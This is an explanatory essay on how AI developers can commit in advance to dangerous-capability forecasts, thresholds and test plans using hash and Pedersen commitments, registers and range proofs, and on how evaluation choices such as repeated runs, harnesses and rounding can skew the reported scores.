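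If Nostradamus can list the possible outcomes in advance, he can start the tree from them and skip the second stage. Kelsey and Kohno's example is a terrorist attack with 256 possible places, 2,048 dates and 32 descriptions. That makes about 17 million predictions, and the attack takes 2^77 steps for a 128-bit hash. The election documents were a small version of this, built with a much faster collision search. Stevens wrote in 2012 that herding an arbitrary prediction was still far from feasible for MD5, but that it was easy when the possible outcomes were listed in advance.

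The developer with 200 tasks has only 201 possible scores, and could use 200 collisions to make one MD5 hash match all of them. With the 2012 method, this would take 200 quad-core PCs a little over a week, because the later rounds of the tournament can't start until the earlier ones finish. Kelsey and Kohno conclude that a hash function open to such collisions cannot, in general, be used to prove that someone knew a secret value.

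### The same deception with a sound hash function

A developer can get the same result without breaking any cryptography by publishing one commitment for each possible outcome, waiting for the score, and opening the one that turned out right. This takes two commitments for a single bit, ten for a forecast in bands of ten percentage points, and 1,001 for a percentage given in tenths, from 0.0 to 100.0. Each commitment requires one hash, so a laptop can produce all 1,001 in well under a second.

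Each of these commitments is hiding and binding, and the one the developer opens passes every check. The deception works because readers think they have seen the developer's only forecast. A developer could fake a perfect record on above-or-below forecasts for five models with ten hashes, two per model.

The developer rarely has to cover every outcome. If it is fairly sure that the model will solve between 35 and 45 tasks, eleven commitments are enough. Thresholds are even easier to cover, because only one has to be lenient enough. The developer could commit to thresholds of 20% and 25%, see the model solve 43 tasks, and open the commitment to 25%. It could do the same with a strict and a lenient test plan.

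A correct opening's value as evidence therefore depends on how many other openings the developer could have revealed. A developer that knows nothing and picks one of ten equally likely bands has a one in ten chance of being right. If it commits separately to four different bands, the chance that one is right rises to four in ten, and if it commits to all ten, one is certain to be right.

### A numbered register

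Outsiders therefore need some way to count. The question came up on a cryptography mailing list soon after the election announcement, in the thread *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*. Simpson (2007) argued that a digital notary would solve the problem by signing a record linking the document to the submitter's identity and the time. Since the notary would have the documents, it would notice if one person submitted several. Donald (2007) replied that real notaries do not keep the documents and do not want to.

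A notary that reads the files would learn the forecast, which is also awkward for a developer that wants secrecy. A register that holds only hashes avoids this, but its operator cannot check whether two entries contradict each other. The operator has to make all entries visible and leave the developer to explain them. Such a register needs four rules.

- Each developer has one account, tied to a verified legal identity, and signs every entry.
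- The register dates and numbers each developer's entries in order and never removes one.
- Each entry states openly which model and test it concerns and whether it is a forecast, a threshold, a test plan or a result. Only the content is secret.
- By a stated date, the developer accounts for every entry, either by opening it or by explaining publicly why it will not.

Suppose a developer has posted ten forecasts for one model and opens number 7. Readers can see the other nine and ask about them, though no register can force the developer to open them. If readers count unopened forecasts as wrong, the developer's record is one out of ten, which is what guessing would produce. This rule is too harsh for some other files, such as attack tasks that the developer never meant to publish, which is one reason to label the entries. Anthropic already keeps a public register of commitments, but for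 software vulnerabilities, not test scores.

The register also has to limit what one entry can contain. Otherwise, a developer could put 1,001 commitments in a single file, register the file's hash, and later open only the commitment it likes. It could also put many predictions in one file and draw attention to the correct one. The register should require each entry to contain one statement in a fixed format, and require the developer to publish the whole file when it opens the commitment.

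### Commitments posted under another name

In *Komitments*, a message to the same mailing list, Clayton (2018) raised this difficulty with someone who had proposed a similar scheme: "you need to show how your scheme detects that the other hashes exist". Timestamping services often let people post anonymously. A developer could register one forecast under its own name and post the other 200 through such a service, a subsidiary or an employee's private account. If one of those turned out right, the developer could produce the file and nonce and claim that the forecast had always been its own.

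No register can reveal these other commitments, but readers can make them useless by counting only entries that the developer signed in a single register it named beforehand. This rule has to be in place before the result is known. Otherwise, the developer could post a different forecast in each of several registers and later choose the register with the correct one.

Clayton also pointed out that if a register accepts unsigned entries, a rival can post many unopenable hashes in the developer's name, making the developer's one honest forecast look like a lucky pick. Requiring the developer to sign each entry prevents this.

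Separate companies could still cooperate. A developer could ask nine friendly firms to each register a different band for its new model, so that one of the ten bands, including its own, is bound to be right. The credit would go to whichever firm had posted that band, which limits what the developer gains. The developer would gain nothing from doing this with thresholds, because a threshold registered by another company isn't evidence of the developer's own standard. A register is therefore a stronger safeguard for thresholds than for forecasts.

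Forecasts can mislead readers even when nobody cheats. If twelve developers each register one random guess among ten equally likely bands, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%. A developer that guessed right is likely to advertise its forecast, so readers should check how the other eleven did.

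## A numerical score: what the commitment can give away

Suppose the developer now forecasts an exact score, 18.7%, instead of a band or just "below". A properly made commitment hides this number as well as it hides one bit. The number can still leak, for example if the developer is careless with the nonce or if its actions in the weeks after it commits reveal the score.

### Guessing the number

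A percentage reported to one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, or only about 10 bits of information. If the hash was made without a nonce, a rival can recover the score by hashing every possible value and looking for a match, as with the 201 possible task counts.

Hashing a longer file does not help if the rival can reconstruct everything in it except the number. *Drew Perttula and Attacks on Convergent Encryption* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2008) calls guessing the missing part a "learn-the-remaining-information attack". Convergent encryption derives each file's key from the file itself, so identical files encrypt identically and a storage service needs only one copy. *The Convergence Secret*, part of the documentation for the Tahoe-LAFS storage system, gives the example of a bank's PDF with pages of standard text around one customer's account number and balance. An attacker who has the standard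 text can try different numbers until the result matches.

A forecast file is likely to resemble that bank document. Once the developer has opened the file for one model, rivals know its wording and layout. A register that requires a fixed format makes the next file even easier to reconstruct. If a test plan is 300 kilobytes, its 1,001 possible versions total about 300 megabytes, which a laptop can hash in a second or two. Wilcox-O'Hearn warns that an unsophisticated user cannot predict when the attack will work, which is a good reason to add a nonce to every file.

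When New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission released records of 173 million trips, it replaced each driver's licence number and each taxi's number with an MD5 hash, but left out the nonce. Vijay Pandurangan, a former Google engineer, looked into one suspiciously busy driver and found that the driver's code was the hash of the character "0". He estimated that there were only about 22 million possible licence and taxi numbers, and computed all their hashes in under two minutes. Within an hour, he had used about ten computers to recover the numbers throughout the data. Schneier (2014), in *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function*, blamed the missing "long random strings". SHA-256 would have failed in the same way, because the attack didn't depend on MD5's weakness to collisions.

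Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned against relying on hashes in *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (2024). They cited a 2012 post by Ed Felten, formerly the agency's chief technologist, who wrote that guessing could reverse the hash of a Social Security number in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. The staff now put the time at seconds. A Social Security number has nine digits and therefore a billion possible values, about a million times as many as the developer's score.

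A nonce prevents this only if rivals cannot guess the nonce too. A four-digit nonce would leave about ten million combinations of nonce and score, less than half as many as Pandurangan hashed in two minutes. The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, recommends at least 128 random bits in RFC 9901, its 2025 standard for digital credentials that reveal only selected items. The standard also requires a new nonce for every hashed item. If the developer used one nonce for both its threshold and its forecast, opening the threshold would publish the nonce, and rivals could then find the forecast in at most 1,001 guesses.

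Reusing a random number is even more harmful in Pedersen's scheme, where a score s and a random number r give the commitment C = g^s h^r. If the commitments to two scores, s and s′, use the same r, dividing the first by the second cancels h^r and leaves g^(s − s′). Anyone can then find the difference between the scores by trying 2,001 possibilities, before the developer opens either commitment.

### Proving "below 20%" without showing the number

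The developer may want to show that the committed score is below the threshold before opening the commitment. It can do this with a range proof, which shows that a hidden number lies in a stated interval and reveals nothing else about it. Pedersen commitments suit such proofs because dividing one commitment by another gives a commitment to the difference between their numbers.

*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) uses this property to let a trading agent show that an order is within a client's limit without revealing the amount. The same construction works for a score. If s counts tenths of a percentage point, the forecast of 18.7% is s = 187, and "below 20%" means s is at most 199.

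1. The developer publishes C = g^s h^r.
2. Anyone can compute D = g^199 / C, which is a commitment to 199 − s, in this case 12.
3. The developer proves that the numbers in C and D both lie between 0 and 255, the range of eight binary digits.

If s were 215, D would be a commitment to −16. Modulo q, that is q − 16, which is far too large to fit in eight binary digits. The two proofs together therefore show that s lies between 0 and 199.

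For the third step, the developer commits to each binary digit separately, choosing the random numbers so that the eight commitments combine into C. It then has to prove that each digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which. If a commitment B contains 0, B is a power of h, and if it contains 1, B/g is a power of h. The developer therefore has to show that it knows the exponent of h for either B or B/g.

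The developer can prove a single case with Schnorr's method. To show that it knows w in Y = h^w, it picks a random k, sends A = h^k, receives a random challenge e and answers with z = k + ew. The verifier checks that h^z = A × Y^e. Someone who knew e in advance could cheat by picking z first and setting A = h^z / Y^e.

The proof for a digit deliberately uses that loophole. The developer chooses the challenge for the false case itself and fakes that proof. The two challenges must add up to e, so the developer cannot also choose the challenge for the true case and must answer it honestly. The verifier sees two valid proofs and cannot tell which is fake. In practice, the developer computes e by hashing the statement and everything it has sent so far, so no one else has to supply it.

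In Gopalakrishna's tests, a proof of this kind for one eight-digit binary number was 7.1 kilobytes and took 191 milliseconds to make. With Bulletproofs, a more compact type of range proof, it was 480 bytes and took 1.9 milliseconds. Even two proofs per score would take negligible storage and time. But a range proof, like an opening, cannot show that the committed number is true. A developer that measured 21.5% and committed to 18.7% could still produce a valid proof.

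The developer could also keep the threshold secret. If it has committed to both a threshold t and a score s, it can divide the commitment to t by the commitment to s to get a commitment to t − s, then prove that t − s is greater than zero. Readers learn little from this proof alone, because the hidden threshold could be 100%, and almost any score would be below that.

### How quickly the answers add up

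A yes-or-no answer gives away at most one bit on average, though an unexpected answer can give away more. If a rival considers all 1,001 scores equally likely, "below 20%" leaves 200 of them and gives away about 2.3 bits. "Not below 20%" leaves 801 and gives away only 0.3 bits, so the average is about 0.7 bits.

A question is most informative when it splits the remaining values in half. Ten such questions are enough to identify one of 1,001 values. For s = 187, a rival could ask whether s is at most 500 (yes), 250 (yes), 125 (no), 188 (yes), 157 (no), 173 (no), 181 (no), 185 (no), 187 (yes) and 186 (no), which leaves only 187.

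No sensible developer would answer all ten questions, but it might answer different ones for different people. Suppose an insurer asks for proof that the score is below 19%, and a large customer asks for proof that it is below 18%. The developer gives the insurer its proof but refuses the customer. If the insurer and the customer tell each other what happened, they will suspect that the score is one of the ten values from 18.0% to 18.9%. The refusal is informative because nobody can prove a false statement, and outsiders will assume the developer would have given the proof if it could. To avoid this, the developer should announce before testing which single statement it will prove for every model, and decline all other requests.

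### Building on a commitment without reading it

The algebra that makes range proofs easy also lets a rival alter a commitment it cannot read. From C = g^s h^r, the rival can compute C × g = g^(s+1) h^r, which is a commitment to s + 1. The rival cannot open this new commitment yet because it does not know s. But once the developer publishes s and r, the rival can publish s + 1 and the same r, and its opening will pass the check.

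The small numbers used earlier for Pedersen's scheme (p = 23, g = 2, h = 3) illustrate this. There, 18 was a commitment to 1 with r = 2. The rival doubles 18 to get 36, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23, and publishes 13. When the developer opens its commitment, the rival opens 13 as a commitment to 2, also with r = 2. The check succeeds because 2² × 3² is also 36.

This does not break the hiding property, since the rival learns nothing about s before the opening, but it can still cause harm. *Efficient and Non-Interactive Non-Malleable Commitment* (Di Crescenzo, Katz and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of an auction, where a bidder must not be able to see a commitment to x and produce one to x + 1. Similarly, a rival AI company could take the developer's commitment to its threshold, divide it by g^10 and publish the result as its own. Once both commitments were opened,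 the rival would appear to have independently chosen a threshold exactly one percentage point stricter.

Dolev, Dwork and Naor's *Non-Malleable Cryptography* introduced the property that rules this out. In a non-malleable commitment scheme, seeing someone's commitment does not help anyone else commit to a different but related value. Formally, an adversary who sees the commitment must have at most a negligible advantage over one who does not in producing a related value. For a scheme like Pedersen's, where any commitment could in principle contain any number, the adversary must also open its commitment successfully.

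*Efficient Non-Malleable Commitment Schemes* (Fischlin and Fischlin, 2009) shows that requiring every committer to prove it knows the number in its commitment does not stop a rival from committing to s + 1, where s is the developer's score, if the rival can run its own proof while the developer is still giving one. The rival passes the challenge e it receives on to the developer, takes the developer's answer for s, and adds e to get a valid answer for s + 1.

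Di Crescenzo and colleagues prevent such attacks with a commitment in three parts. The developer first commits to a secret key, then commits to the number using public parameters that depend on the first part, and finally adds a tag computed with the key. A rival that reuses the first part does not know the key, so it cannot compute a valid tag for an altered number. If the rival replaces the first part, the parameters change and it can no longer use the developer's opening. The scheme takes only one message, which suits a developer committing to the whole public, but someone trustworthy has to generate the parameters.

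The defence is simpler with a hash. The developer's name in the file already prevents a rival from passing off a copy as its own, and a hash has no algebraic structure that the rival could use to shift the score. Fischlin and Fischlin argue that a scheme like Halevi and Micali's is non-malleable if the hash function behaves like a random oracle, but they caution that this is only some evidence of security in practice.

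In Pedersen's scheme, including a name in the committed number gives no such protection. Suppose each company has a numerical code, and the developer, whose code is A, commits to 10,000A + s. A rival with code B can multiply the commitment by g^(10,000(B − A) + 1) to get a commitment to 10,000B + s + 1, which carries the rival's name. The developer should instead attach a proof that it knows s and r, and hash its name into the challenge. The rival cannot adapt that proof, because a different name gives a different challenge. Gopalakrishna uses the same method to tie each proof to the agents involved.

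### When and how often the developer commits

A public register shows when the developer made each commitment and what kind of statement it concerns. Rivals who see a new entry marked "forecast, cyber test" learn that another model is approaching its tests, even if they never find out the number. Gopalakrishna notes the same limit for the trading agents, since a burst of checks on order sizes reveals that someone is trading.

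The number of entries can also give away the result. Suppose the developer commits to a plan for extra safeguards only when a model reaches the threshold. Anyone who sees a second entry appear after the test will know the score was at least 20%. The IETF standard recommends adding decoy hashes when an item's presence would reveal something. The developer could get the same effect by committing to a plan after every test, even if the plan is only that no extra safeguards are necessary.

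A former OpenAI safety researcher who posts as sjadler raised a similar problem in a 2026 forum exchange about the logs of AI agents. If a company published hashes of its agents' logs almost in real time, it would find it harder to rewrite the record after an incident. But sjadler stopped short of recommending this, partly because the hashes might reveal other things. The only one another participant could think of was the number of agent runs, which they suggested hiding by also publishing hashes of random strings. sjadler replied that the volume would show how much AI labour the company was using, and that dips when employees were offline would hint at how closely people were directing the agents.

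The other participant also proposed publishing a commitment every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. Each would cover the whole log so far without revealing its length or whether it contained anything new. After an incident, the company could reveal one entry and prove that it was in the log and that the company had only ever added to the log. The participant cited ChatGPT for the claim that this was feasible, and the exchange did not cover the cost of publishing 1.7 million commitments a day.

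For forecasts and thresholds, once a month would be enough. On the first of each month, the developer could register one entry for each danger it tests for, and write "nothing this month" in the file when it had nothing to commit to. It would have to open those files eventually, or readers would count them as failed forecasts. The numbered register described earlier requires the public label to name the model, but here the name would have to stay inside the file until the opening, because a public name would show which months had a real commitment.

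Even if a company publishes entries regularly, its later actions can reveal information about the score. Suppose it commits to a measured result on Monday and restricts the model's cyber abilities to verified users on Thursday. If it always does this when the score reaches the 20% threshold, and one time in ten otherwise, a rival that initially saw a 50% chance that the score was at least 20% should now be 91% confident. The company should accept this leak, since delaying a safeguard to keep the score secret would defeat the purpose of the test. It can avoid the problem by turning the safeguards on before every test and lifting them only later, so that outsiders can't infer anything about the score from their introduction.

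### Opening the verdict or the number

At release, the developer can open the exact score or reveal only the verdict, "below 20%". The exact score is more useful to rivals, because scores for three successive models show how fast the developer is improving and roughly what its next model will score, while three verdicts of "below 20%" show very little.

The number also gives everyone else much better evidence of the developer's forecasting skill. Suppose the model solves 37 tasks, or 18.5%, so the forecast of 18.7% is off by 0.2 percentage points. A developer that picked one of the 1,001 values at random would land within one point only about 2% of the time. If a good forecaster does so half the time, this one result raises a reader's confidence that the developer is a good forecaster from 50% to 96%. The same increase took five correct one-bit forecasts in the earlier calculation. Comparing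 the developer with random guessing is generous, because even a mediocre forecaster can extrapolate from previous models. If a mediocre forecaster would land within one point 10% of the time, the reader's confidence rises to only 83%.

A bare verdict of "below" can also conceal the manipulation that outsiders most want to detect, such as the developer discarding four solved tasks to get under the threshold. If the developer had to publish the result as 39 out of 196, readers would see how close the score was to the threshold and ask what had happened to the other four tasks.

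A developer that wants to reveal only the verdict could commit to the verdict and the number separately, each with its own nonce, and open only the verdict. The IETF's credentials work similarly. But outsiders could not check that the verdict matched the unopened number, which might be 21.5%. A range proof avoids this problem because it derives the verdict from the committed number.

With a Pedersen commitment, the developer could publish the range proof at release and reveal the exact score by opening the commitment a year later. By then the score would probably be of little use to rivals, because scores on such tests rise so fast, but researchers could still use it to check how well the developer had understood its model. The developer should announce the opening date when it makes the commitment, so that outsiders notice if it misses the date.

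## A numerical score: when the measured result counts as a match

When the developer reveals its forecast of 18.7%, anyone can use the hash to check that this is the number it committed to, but not to decide whether the forecast was right. The test has 200 tasks, so the model can score 18.5% in one run by solving 37 tasks, or 19% by solving 38, but nothing in between. An average of exactly 18.7% requires at least five runs, with 187 successes in 1,000 attempts. If the file contains only "18.7%", a reader cannot tell whether the developer planned to average five runs or just wrote down a number between two possible scores.

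### Writing the number down

The scores "0.2", "0.20" and "20%" are equal but have different hashes. A developer that keeps the exact file will have no trouble, but one that keeps only the number and the nonce might later type "0.20" where the file had "0.2", and its honest opening would fail the check. Software can also change the digits, because most programs store decimal fractions in binary, which cannot represent 0.1 exactly. Adding 0.1 and 0.2 therefore typically gives 0.30000000000000004. The simplest remedy is to commit to whole numbers, such as 40 and 200 instead of 0.2, and Pedersen's scheme requires whole numbers anyway.

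Ambiguous wording does more damage than inconsistent formatting, because the commitment still opens successfully and the dispute over what it means starts afterwards. On a 200-task test, "at least 20" could mean 20% or 20 tasks, and the second is twice as strict because 20 tasks is only 10%. "Above 20%" and "at least 20%" lead to different verdicts when the model solves exactly 40 tasks.

Rounding can also decide the verdict. The developer that discarded four solved tasks had 39 out of 196, which is 19.9% to one decimal place and 20% to the nearest whole number, so it crosses the threshold only under the second rounding rule. A forecast of 19% has a similar problem if the model solves 37 of 200 tasks, or 18.5%. The rule usually taught in school rounds this up to 19%, but the programming language Python by default rounds a half to the nearest even number, which is 18. The developer can avoid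 these problems by comparing before it rounds. A score is at least 20% exactly when five times the number of solved tasks is at least the number attempted. Here, 5 × 39 is 195, which is less than 196, so the score is below the threshold.

### How much a score varies by chance

AI models usually generate their answers with some randomness, so a model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Its true rate is the share of tasks it would solve on average over a very large number of runs. Suppose that the model solves each of n tasks with the same probability p, and that success on one task has no bearing on success on another. The standard error, which measures how far a single run typically lands from the true rate, is then

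√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.2 and n = 200, the standard error is √0.0008, or 2.8 percentage points. About two-thirds of runs score within one standard error of the true rate, between roughly 17% and 23%. The model solves exactly 40 of the 200 tasks in only about 7% of runs.

A model close to the threshold can therefore land on the wrong side of it by chance. If the true rate is 22%, the chance that a single run falls below 40 tasks is, coincidentally, also about 22%. If the true rate is 18%, a single run reaches 40 or more about 26% of the time, and the developer has to add safeguards that its own standard did not call for.

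Real tasks differ in difficulty, and their outcomes can depend on one another. Differences in difficulty can reduce the variation between runs. If the model always solves 44 of the 200 tasks and never solves the other 156, it scores 22% every time. Clustering increases the variation. Suppose the tasks come in 40 groups of five, each group built on one practice system, and the model either breaks into a system and solves all five tasks or solves none. The test then has only 40 independent outcomes, so the standard error at a true rate of 20% grows to 6.3 points, and a model with a true rate of 22% falls below the threshold 32% of the time. Most tests probably lie between these extremes, so the developer should record which tasks belong together and calculate the standard error from the groups.

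Repeating the test also doesn't show how the model would do on tasks outside it. The model that always solves the same 44 tasks has no run-to-run error, but it could easily have scored 19% or 25% on another 200 tasks of the same kind.

### Running the test more than once

A developer that runs the test five times and reports the lowest score has a much better chance of staying under the threshold. With a true rate of 22%, each independent run reaches 40 tasks with probability 0.777, so the chance that at least one of the five falls short is 1 − 0.777^5, or about 72%. If the developer has to average the five runs, the chance of an average below 20% is only about 6%. When a file mentions "the score" without fixing the estimator (the rule that turns many outcomes into one number), the developer can choose between the lowest score and the average after seeing the results.

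Developers can select among models as well as among runs. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which showed that one frontier lab had tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The lab then published the top scorer. On a danger test, a developer would prefer the lowest scorer. If 27 variants all had a true rate of 25%, the chance that at least one would solve fewer than 40 tasks would be about two in three. That variant would be no safer to release, since its true rate is also 25%.

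Some testers count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in several attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test of OpenAI's model, reports that Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average in one set of exercises and solved 20 of 22 tasks "at least once" in another. Readers cannot convert an average success rate into a count of tasks solved at least once, or the reverse. If a model averages 20% on 200 tasks because it has a 20% chance on each, the expected number it solves at least once rises from 40 with one attempt to 134 with five. If it averages 20% because it always solves the same 40 tasks and never the rest, the number stays at 40.

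The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has an exercise called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. A developer could report the same result as a success, a 30% success rate, or an average of 69% of the steps completed.

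The news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* says that a later checkpoint of the same model, a version saved later in its development, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the doubling from 30% is weak evidence of improvement. Two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The later checkpoint also solved a second exercise, on an industrial control system, that no earlier model had passed, which is better evidence. A developer that committed to "Claude Mythos Preview" without specifying the checkpoint could have reported either 30% or 60%.

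### Choosing a tolerance

A forecast needs a tolerance because an exact match is mostly luck. Suppose the developer knows that its model's true rate is 18.7% and forecasts that number. A single run will land within one percentage point of the forecast only 28% of the time. The good forecaster imagined earlier, who comes that close half the time, would need to average several runs. Averaging five would raise the chance to about 61%.

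The table compares this developer with a guesser who knows only that the score will be between 10% and 30% and picks a number in that range at random. The reader starts out thinking the forecast is equally likely to have come from either one.

| Tolerance, in percentage points | Chance of a match if the developer knows the true rate | Chance of a match for the guesser | Reader's confidence in the developer after a match | After a miss |
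|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 28% | 10% | 74% | 44% |
| ±3 | 72% | 30% | 71% | 28% |
| ±5 | 93% | 50% | 65% | 12% |

A match within one point is the best evidence of skill, but even a perfectly informed developer would miss it nearly three times in four, and the press would report that it had been wrong. Within five points, the developer almost always matches, but the guesser also matches half the time. With 200 tasks, ±3 points is a sensible compromise. No tolerance makes a single forecast very informative, and a larger test would help more than a better-chosen tolerance.

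Real forecasters would do worse than these figures suggest, because they do not know the true rate and have to extrapolate from earlier models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* illustrates how far off an expert extrapolation can be. The AI Security Institute measures the length of cyber task, in human expert time, that models can complete at a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). At the first rate, the length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and at the second by a factor of nearly six. A careful, honest developer that relied on the first estimate could have made a forecast that missed by more than any reasonable tolerance.

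The committed file has to state the tolerance, or the developer could choose one to fit the result. If the model solves 43 tasks, its score of 21.5% is 2.8 points above the forecast, and a developer choosing at that moment could set the tolerance at three points to make it a match. The tolerance applies only to the forecast, not to the 20% threshold for safeguards. Even if the score counts as a match, the model has crossed the threshold that the forecast placed it under, so the developer still owes the safeguards.

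### Committing to probabilities

The developer could commit to probabilities instead of a tolerance. For example, it could state a 65% chance that the score will be below 20%, which is what a true rate of 18.7% implies for a single run. Readers would then need a rule for grading such statements that does not reward exaggeration.

The Brier score is one that works. If the developer states a probability p and the score does come out below 20%, its penalty is (1 − p)². Otherwise the penalty is p². A developer that really believes in 65% expects a penalty of

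0.65(1 − p)² + 0.35p² = 0.2275 + (p − 0.65)².

The last term is zero only when p = 0.65, so the developer does best by stating what it believes. Claiming 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.35, and claiming 50% would raise it to 0.25. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Simpler rules often lack it. If the penalty were 1 − p after a "below" result and p otherwise, the expected penalty would be 0.65 − 0.3p, which is lowest at p = 1, so the developer should claim 100%.

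The developer can extend this method to the full range of results by writing down a probability for each of the 201 possible scores and committing to the list in a file of a few kilobytes. Readers can then grade the list with the same kind of rule. A less certain developer spreads its probabilities more widely, so nobody has to agree on how close a result must be to count as a match.

Proper scoring needs a long record to distinguish skill from luck. The developer that states 65% receives a penalty of either 0.1225 or 0.4225, while someone who always says 50% receives 0.25. The developer's average advantage is 0.0225 per forecast, which would take roughly 160 such forecasts to stand out clearly from chance, and no developer releases that many frontier models. Stating probabilities for all 201 scores reveals skill faster, because the exact score carries more information than the verdict, but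 three or four openings still support only modest conclusions. A scoring rule also doesn't provide the yes-or-no verdict that a threshold requires.

### The same model under different setups

The test setup often affects a score more than sampling error does. ARC Prize runs ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of simple games whose rules the player has to work out. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

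The gap persisted in the next version. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, about 30 points more than without it.

Each harness also had six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 17.5% at "low" and, oddly, 35.2% at "none". On the other, all six scores were above 96%, with the best, 99.9%, at "high" and 98.6% at the maximum setting. Each headline figure is therefore the best of six scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that ARC Prize published the full set on the day Astra launched, so readers could see this. A developer testing in private could choose to report any of the twelve scores.

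OpenAI and ARC Prize had disagreed over the right setup before. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder, OpenAI ran the model on its own software and argued that a benchmark always measures the surrounding setup too, while ARC Prize answered that fair comparison requires a standard setup. ARC Prize now reports results from both because it considers them useful for different questions. For a dangerous-capability test, the stronger setup is usually the relevant one, because a capable attacker would use the best software available. Outsiders therefore have reason to scrutinize any plan that specifies a minimal harness.

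Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the choice of tasks. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts on one set of attack scenarios. On another set, which uses real software and hardware, it succeeded in 14% to 17% of attempts at the three lower difficulty levels and in none at the highest. It would have crossed a 20% threshold on the first set but not on the second.

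Changes in grading can alter a comparison even when the models' answers stay the same. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (Lu, Zhu and Li, 2026) took two methods for finding relations between the people and places mentioned in a document, and kept the same answers from each throughout. It measured how much better each method did on relations within one sentence than on relations spread over several. Under the original answer key, this gap was 3.1 points larger for the first method. Under a revised key, published to fix omissions in the original, it was 0.5 points smaller, which amounts to a tie. The paper reports thirteen such reversals across its tests, ten of them due to a single choice about where to set the cut-off for counting an answer as positive.

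### Results close to the threshold

Astra is the best-known recent case of a result near a danger threshold. OpenAI at first could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and weeks later concluded that it had. It then limited the model's release. OpenAI defines the Critical level in words, so it had no numerical interval to compare with the threshold in either assessment.

Part of the evidence was OpenAI's internal version of ExploitBench, which has only 20 software flaws. Each flaw in a test of that size is worth five percentage points, and the standard error at a true rate of 50% is 11 points. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. This is arguably more telling than its score, because OpenAI's threshold concerns attacks on such flaws. A plan that counted only how many of the 20 flaws Astra exploited would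 have left this finding out. A developer that commits to a numerical threshold should therefore say that other evidence can raise the verdict but not lower it.

The "cannot rule out" standard can also be applied to numerical scores. If the model's true rate were exactly at the 20% threshold, it would solve 30 or fewer of the 200 tasks only about 4% of the time, and 50 or more about 5% of the time. A score of 30 or below is therefore fairly strong evidence that the true rate is below the threshold, and a score of 50 or above is fairly strong evidence that it is above. A score from 31 to 49, including the 43 in the running example, leaves the question open.

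A cautious developer would treat every score in that middle zone as a crossing. This would cause many false alarms, since a model with a true rate of 15% would trigger the safeguards about 45% of the time. A developer that acts only on scores of 50 or more would miss a model with a true rate of 22% about 83% of the time. Using the score alone, with the line at 40, splits the errors more evenly. The best rule depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with an unnecessary delay, and for serious attacks the cautious rule seems right.

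More testing also narrows the open zone, to between about 18% and 22% with 1,000 independent attempts. The developer cannot reasonably choose the rule after seeing a result of 43, because the cautious and lenient rules lead to opposite verdicts on it.

### When the test does not go to plan

A plan can settle all of this and still run into unforeseen events. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

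Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login credentials, but in effect they started as an attacker who already had a foothold. An unrelated fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs.

The error made the task easier, so it weakens the claim that the Astra models can break in from outside, but not the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed even with the extra access. The institute cautioned that more time, more tokens or different prompting might have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. If the institute had committed to a plan in which the models start outside the network, a strict reader would say that the planned test never took place, and would discard a lot of information as a result. The institute plans to test the two starting points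 separately in the next version.

A developer can plan for the direction of an error without predicting the error itself. A "below" result still holds if the error helped the model, but if the error hindered it, as a broken tool would, the result is worthless and the developer should have to repeat the test. Without such a rule, a developer that benefits from low scores will find it easy to overlook the broken tool.

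How to count the interrupted run is a similar but smaller question. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11 runs if that run is excluded, and in 11 of 12 if it counts as a failure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports success in all 11 runs that finished, which gives readers the information they need. On a dangerous-capability test, the safe convention is to repeat an interrupted attempt and, if it still can't finish, count it as solved.

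The four "faulty" tasks from the running example need a similar rule. If faults had nothing to do with whether the model solved a task, the chance that all four would be among the 43 it solved is about 1 in 500. That looks suspicious, but there may be a good explanation, such as the hidden string being visible without a break-in. Readers would have to see the tasks to judge. It is better for someone who has not seen the results to check all 200 tasks for faults, and for the developer to publish the score both ways, as 43 out of 200 and 39 out of 196.

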